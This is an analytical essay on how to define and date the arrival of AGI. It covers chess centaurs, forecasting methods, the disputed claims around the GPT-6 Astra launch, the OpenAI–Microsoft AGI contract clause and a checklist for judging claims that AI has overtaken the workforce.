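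People kept contributing for longest in correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move and consult any program. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes a 2017 game that he won with a move he had prepared in advance and that programs had missed. He later won the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. The winner of the fifth championship had twelve more wins than losses. Strong events now regularly end without a win. These results are consistent with people no longer contributing much, but they don't prove it, since two perfect players might draw every game whether or not a person helped.

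#### The profession survived

The chess program Stockfish is now rated nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human ever, according to TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*. Under the standard rating formula, a player 800 points behind can expect to score about 1% of the points. Programs and people mostly earn ratings in separate competitions, so the true figure could differ. Yet D. Gukesh and Javokhir Sindarov are playing for the human world title in Geneva in December 2026, with a prize fund of $2.5 million, according to The Indian Express' *Gukesh vs Sindarov, World Chess Championship 2026* (2026).

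Computers have greatly changed how professional chess players work. Players can't use programs during a game, but they prepare with them constantly, and masters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory after checking them by computer. Programs have their own championships, including one that The New Atlantis describes as a month of uninterrupted play streamed online, but these have not replaced the human title match. Machines have passed the capability threshold in chess, and they could easily play more games than all human professionals. But if output means what audiences and sponsors pay for, machines have probably not passed the output threshold.

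This last result doesn't carry over to most work. Chess fans pay to watch people compete, whereas someone who files an insurance claim wants it settled correctly and doesn't mind who does it. We also can't tell from a world title match how many lower-ranked players earn a living. Chess is better evidence that the dates for one activity can be far apart. A computer first won a match against a world champion 16 to 20 years before the centaurs' advantage probably ended, even though chess has fixed rules and a clear result.

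Other work could take more or less time than chess did. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) relays a remark by the writer Gwern Branwen, who saw no chance of any useful pairing of human and machine lasting more than ten years. A commenter replied that this doesn't follow from games in which both players see everything and have limited options. Chess only partly supports Branwen, since centaurs lasted at least 15 years counting from León, but perhaps only 8 to 12 counting from the last human win over a top program. In an office, people can also contribute by finding out what a client wants, which has no equivalent in chess. On the other hand, AI now does part of its own development, whereas chess programs depended on people to improve them.

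### Alternatives to one date

**A date for each threshold** is the smallest improvement on a single date. AI hasn't passed the capability threshold for cognitive work as a whole, since even the best model still fails most freelance projects and no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. The rough median estimate for the capacity threshold is around the end of 2026, but only for work that AI can already do and only if every chip runs models. No available method directly dates the output threshold. Forecasters can also use more finely divided stages. The AI Futures Project's stages, which Todd recommends over the term AGI, run from the Automated Coder through the full automation of AI research to superintelligence.

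**A date for each occupation** is more useful than a single date to an employer or a student choosing a career, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that sectors will reach this point at different times. Software engineering seems closest on today's evidence, although AI companies still employ engineers to direct and review the work. In investment banking, 2026 tests of earlier models found no output fit to send to a client. A list of dates would have no entry for most occupations, because nobody has tested AI on the whole job.

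Combining the dates into one brings back the original problem. Suppose that four occupations employ 10%, 30%, 40% and 20% of cognitive workers, and AI overtakes them in 2027, 2029, 2033 and 2050. AI outperforms "most" workers from 2033 and "all" of them from 2050, while the average date, weighted by employment, falls in 2034. All three are correct summaries of the same forecast, but a reader who sees only one can't tell that AI overtakes 40% of these workers before 2030.

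**A capability profile over time** does not require choosing a threshold. Evaluators would measure the same set of abilities in each new system and publish every score. The profile would show, for example, that the best result on freelance projects rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026, while the memory-storage score on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues stayed at zero from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

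Profiles also help show what is holding AI back. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* reports that AI scored 70.8% on a visual test and people scored 88.9%, a gap that ordinary progress might close. When judging whether videos were physically plausible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. These figures predate the current models, which illustrates the main practical difficulty that a profile is useful only if someone keeps running all the tests. Todd adds that even full marks might not be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to benchmark.

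**A probability range** still estimates a date but also shows how uncertain the estimate is. The middle half of the mid-2026 Metaculus forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2036, so forecasters gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive before March 2028. A range doesn't fix a poor definition, however, and the forecast's definition of general AI still depends partly on assembling a model car.

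| What to report | What it gives for the systems of December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One date | 2020, 2025 or not yet, depending on the source | Hides the definition |
| A date per threshold | Capability not passed; capacity possibly about now, for work AI can do; output undated | Says little about any one job |
| A date per occupation | Software engineering closest; most occupations untested | Needs many tests and doesn't add up to one answer |
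| A profile over time | Fast gains on freelance projects; no current official score for memory | Gives no moment to act on |
| A probability range | A 25% chance before March 2028, by Metaculus's tests | Only as good as the definition |

These methods work best together. A forecaster can attach a range to each threshold and use a profile to explain why the range for capability is so wide. An employer would do better to start with an occupation and ask which abilities in the profile it depends on. A single, clearly defined trigger is still the right choice for a contract or a law, as long as it measures what the parties care about, such as whether AI can do a company's research without its staff.

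## Judging a claim that the threshold has been passed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by welcoming reporters to the AGI era. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. The following week, the AGI Society pointed out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

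Brockman made a stronger claim on some occasions than on others. The AGI Society quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there" and cites Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, but the transcript doesn't contain those words. In the interview, Brockman says that the AGI era has begun and that the previous model, Astra or the next one will cross "most people's AGI threshold". The stronger remark fits Goldstuck's account of the briefing in *AI is now superior to humans*. In that account, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, but said he personally thought it did. OpenAI made no formal claim in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

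In March, Huang defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). He didn't mention this definition in his September post, but he did promise 400,000 more of Nvidia's chips, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Such an incentive is a good reason to want evidence from someone else, though it doesn't make a claim false.

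### How Astra did on published tests

The AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed. Astra's clearest success was on ARC-AGI-3, where it scored 99.9% with its own memory features turned on. It also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It scored lower on work done through a computer, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

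Nobody had run some of the other proposed tests on Astra. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain by its design. The society also separated Astra's abilities from those of the internal OpenAI model that found the Navier–Stokes proof, since Astra only formalised and checked that proof. This distinction matters less for a claim about AI in general, but employers still can't replace staff with the internal model because it isn't for sale.

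Independent tests by Artificial Analysis were less favorable to Astra. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It ranked lower than Sol on GDPval-AA v2, a test of workplace tasks, and cost about 75% more per task on general evaluations, but it needed far fewer tokens for software engineering.

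Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University criticised OpenAI for changing published scores around the launch. The ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9% on the website. Both numbers match ARC Prize's results at different reasoning-effort settings, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better run. OpenAI also cut Astra's reported hallucination rate, which measures how often the model makes things up, from 4.2% to 2.0% and then changed it back, which is harder to explain.

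Researchers disagreed about the verdict largely because they meant different things by AGI. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could attempt an open-ended range of tasks, even though they did many badly. Joscha Bach, an early promoter of the idea of AGI, replies that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and use far less computing power. Ben Goertzel, another early promoter, found that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster. Goertzel would not call Astra an AGI for its speed alone, but that speed would count towards the capacity threshold.

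Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because she thinks no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge it by.

The economist Basil Halperin would look at the bond market instead. If investors expected AI to make everyone much richer, they would have less reason to save, and real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise. His rule of thumb, as Roytburg reports it, is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres. But Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a point on average around major model releases.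 Bond yields are evidence of how much growth investors expect from AI, which is closer to the output threshold. They are weak evidence of capability, since investors could think a model very capable and still expect companies to adopt it slowly.

### What a usable definition needs

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard. Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten tasks and said that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. Almost no adult could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which is one of the ten. Marcus in turn accused Shane Legg of lowering the bar by defining AGI as better than typical human performance on tasks that people can typically do.

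In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) asks what a definition must contain for independent judges to use it to rule on a claim. The framework rates each definition high, partial or low on five criteria, and doesn't combine the ratings because a total would hide where a definition is weak. OpenAI's charter definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is the example of a definition based on economic substitution, meaning AI's ability to replace human labour. The framework rates this definition partial on all five criteria.

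| Criterion | What earns a high rating | Why the charter gets "partial" |
|---|---|---|
| Testability | A test or threshold whose result others could reproduce | Doesn't say whether AI must be able to do the work or must actually be doing it |
| Generality | A broad set of domains fixed in advance, or success in unfamiliar conditions | Whoever applies the definition chooses the occupations |
| Autonomy | A clear statement of whether the system must act on its own | Requires autonomy but gives no way to check for it |
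| Standard of comparison | A precise description of whom or what the system must match | Doesn't specify which workers, at what cost or quality |
| Stability | The same meaning over time, with a record of any changes | No rule for updating the set of occupations as the economy changes |

If "most" means more than half, Astra passes on OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam but fails on AutomationBench, and the charter gives no reason to prefer one test to another. None of the three scores shows that Astra outperforms people, because each measures task completion without comparing Astra with workers.

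A separate audit in the framework covers who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or challenge it, and who can change the rules. OpenAI wrote the charter and can benefit from either verdict, since declaring AGI may help the company raise money and denying AGI may help it avoid regulation. The charter doesn't assign anyone to certify the result and offers no outside appeal.

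People may not accept the answer they get from a well-specified definition. Aguilera Briones rates the ARC-AGI approach high on testability, generality and standard of comparison. In 2025, the best competition entry scored 24% on the test's second version, which did not support a claim of AGI under this approach. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8% on that version, but ARC Prize doesn't treat high scores on its tests as proof of AGI. Judges can apply a highly rated definition consistently, but it may not capture what they care about.

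The ratings need checking. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them alone, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other judges would give the same ratings.

### A contract that depended on AGI

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI for a contract worth billions of dollars. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so both companies needed to know when the pre-AGI period would end.

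A 2023 agreement, which The Information described in December 2024, added a financial measure. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. This measure left room for argument because the systems only had to be able to generate the profits, so someone would have had to judge that ability before the money came in.

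In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Until then, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and to offering OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. But its rights to models and products would now run through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier, so a declaration would have less effect than before.

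The panel was an improvement, because OpenAI could no longer free itself from obligations just by announcing that the threshold had been passed. However, the full agreement was private, so outsiders couldn't check the definition the panel would apply. In February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process were unchanged.

Two months later, the companies removed most of what depended on them. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. Aguilera Briones notes that the public documents don't give a reason for the change or specify whether the panel still has a role. Brockman's remarks in September therefore had no apparent effect on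 what OpenAI owed Microsoft. Six months earlier, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and the companies would have had strong reasons to argue over it.

### Searching for a task that AI fails

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, the Google DeepMind co-founder proposes a procedure that goes beyond a fixed list of tests. Evaluators first assemble a very broad set of cognitive tasks and measure how well people do them. If an AI system matches people on the whole set, others then look for a task that people can typically do and the system can't. When they can no longer find one, Legg would conclude that AGI is probably here. In a later version, reported by The Decoder, teams search for months with access to every detail of the system.

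The search makes it much harder for a developer to pass by training on known questions. It also lets critics such as Walsh prove their point with a single confirmed failure. Legg accepts that a search can't prove that no gap exists, but thinks a gap that nobody can find with some effort doesn't matter in practice.

The effort needed to find failures depends on how rare they are. Suppose a system fails one ordinary task in 1,000. Testers who picked tasks at random would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of finding a failure. Skilled testers who knew the system's weaknesses would need far fewer. A claim that a system has passed the threshold should therefore state who searched for failures, for how long and with what access.

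Current models would probably fail Legg's test. Google's *Humanity's First Exam* contains questions that people find easy but even the best models don't get right every time. The result is less clear if one correct answer is enough, since those models answered nearly all of them correctly on a single try. Judges would have to decide in advance whether occasional mistakes count against a model, because people make them too.

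The procedure needs changing before it can test a claim about the workforce, because employers pay for many skills that most people don't have. Evaluators would recruit people from each occupation and ask them to find a task that an ordinary colleague does routinely and the AI can't do. They should also count the working hours spent on such tasks, since an AI that can't solve a child's puzzle may still be able to do an accountant's job.

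### A checklist for claims about the whole workforce

Anyone who judges a claim that AI has overtaken the workforce should be able to answer these questions from its wording:

- Which people does it compare AI with, and do they work alone or in teams?
- Which tasks does it cover, and did someone fix the list before testing the AI?
- How good does the work have to be?
- What may the AI's work cost, including failed attempts and checking?
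- Which tools and how much human help may the AI use, and what may the people use?
- How much hardware may the AI run on?
- Who grades the work, and do they gain from the result?
- What result would show that the claim is false?

Huang's post answers none of them. The following invented claim answers all eight:

*By 31 December 2026, AI systems on general sale can do at least 90% of the work of the world's cognitive workers, counted in hours, at least as well as the median worker in each occupation working alone. The cost, including checking, is no more than that worker's pay. The AI may use any software the worker has but gets no human help after the initial instructions, and all of this work would need no more than half of the world's AI chips. Professionals with no stake in the result grade the work without knowing who did it. The claim is false if AI falls short on 16 or more of 100 tasks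 drawn at random from that work.*

| Part of the claim | Evidence in late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Median worker in each occupation | GDPval uses experts with 14 years' experience on average, and no test uses a sample of ordinary workers | Unmeasured |
| 90% of working hours | The best model matches freelancers on 41.3% of Remote Labor Index projects, but no test weights tasks by the world's working hours | Unmeasured |
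| At least as good | None of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff | Against, for one employer |
| No more than the worker's pay | List prices imply roughly $9 to $92 per agent-hour, before checking | Varies by country and task |
| No human help | OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided in October | Against, for one kind of work |
| Half of the world's chips | Enough for about 500 million workers on a rough median estimate, when the claim needs 630 to 900 million | Too uncertain to say |
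| Independent, blind grading | GDPval's experts compare unlabelled work, but only on single tasks | Partly available |
| 100 random tasks | Nobody has run this test | Unmeasured |

This claim is unproven and probably false. The strongest evidence against it is the results on quality and human help, but these come from AI companies and a research institute, where the work may be harder than in most offices. The comparison with experts may also understate what AI can do, because a system that loses to someone with 14 years' experience could still beat the median worker.

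Whether the freelance result refutes the claim depends on how common such work is. The best model fell short on 58.7% of the projects. If work like this made up more than about 17% of all cognitive hours, AI would miss the 90% mark even if it did everything else perfectly, because 58.7% of 17% is about 10%. Design, animation and similar freelance projects probably account for less than 17% of hours. The true cutoff is also higher than 17%, because a second human freelancer would fall short of the first on some projects too.

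The cost condition is harder to meet in poorer countries. White-collar pay averages about $45 an hour in the United States but only about $10 in India, even after adjustment for lower local prices. If an agent-hour costs $30 in both countries and replaces one hour of human work, the agent is cheaper than a worker in the United States but not in India. If it replaces four hours of human work, it is cheaper in both, but the cost of checking its work could still make it more expensive in India.

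The hardware estimate starts from about 220 million worker-equivalents at the beginning of 2026, multiplies them by 4.6 for a year's growth and halves the result. The same calculation gives about 30 million workers from the low end of Epoch AI's range and more than 20 billion from the high end. The estimate also assumes that AI can do the work, so even the highest figure would not make the claim true if the quality condition failed.

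The test of 100 random tasks would be stronger evidence than any of these estimates. If AI could do exactly 90% of the work, it would fail 10 tasks on average. It would fail 16 or more only about 4% of the time, so that many failures would be good evidence that the true share is below 90%. Four or fewer failures, which would happen only about 2% of the time, would be good evidence that the share is above 90%. Anything from five to 15 would leave the question open, and a larger sample would be needed.

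Such a test need not be expensive. If the tasks took seven hours on average, as in GDPval, paying people to do all 100 at $45 an hour would cost $31,500, plus the cost of grading. Drawing the sample is the difficult part, because no catalogue lists the world's cognitive work with the hours people spend on each task. A claim limited to the United States would be easier to test, because official statistics there already list the tasks in each occupation and the number of people who work in it. Researchers would mainly need to survey workers about how they divide their time.
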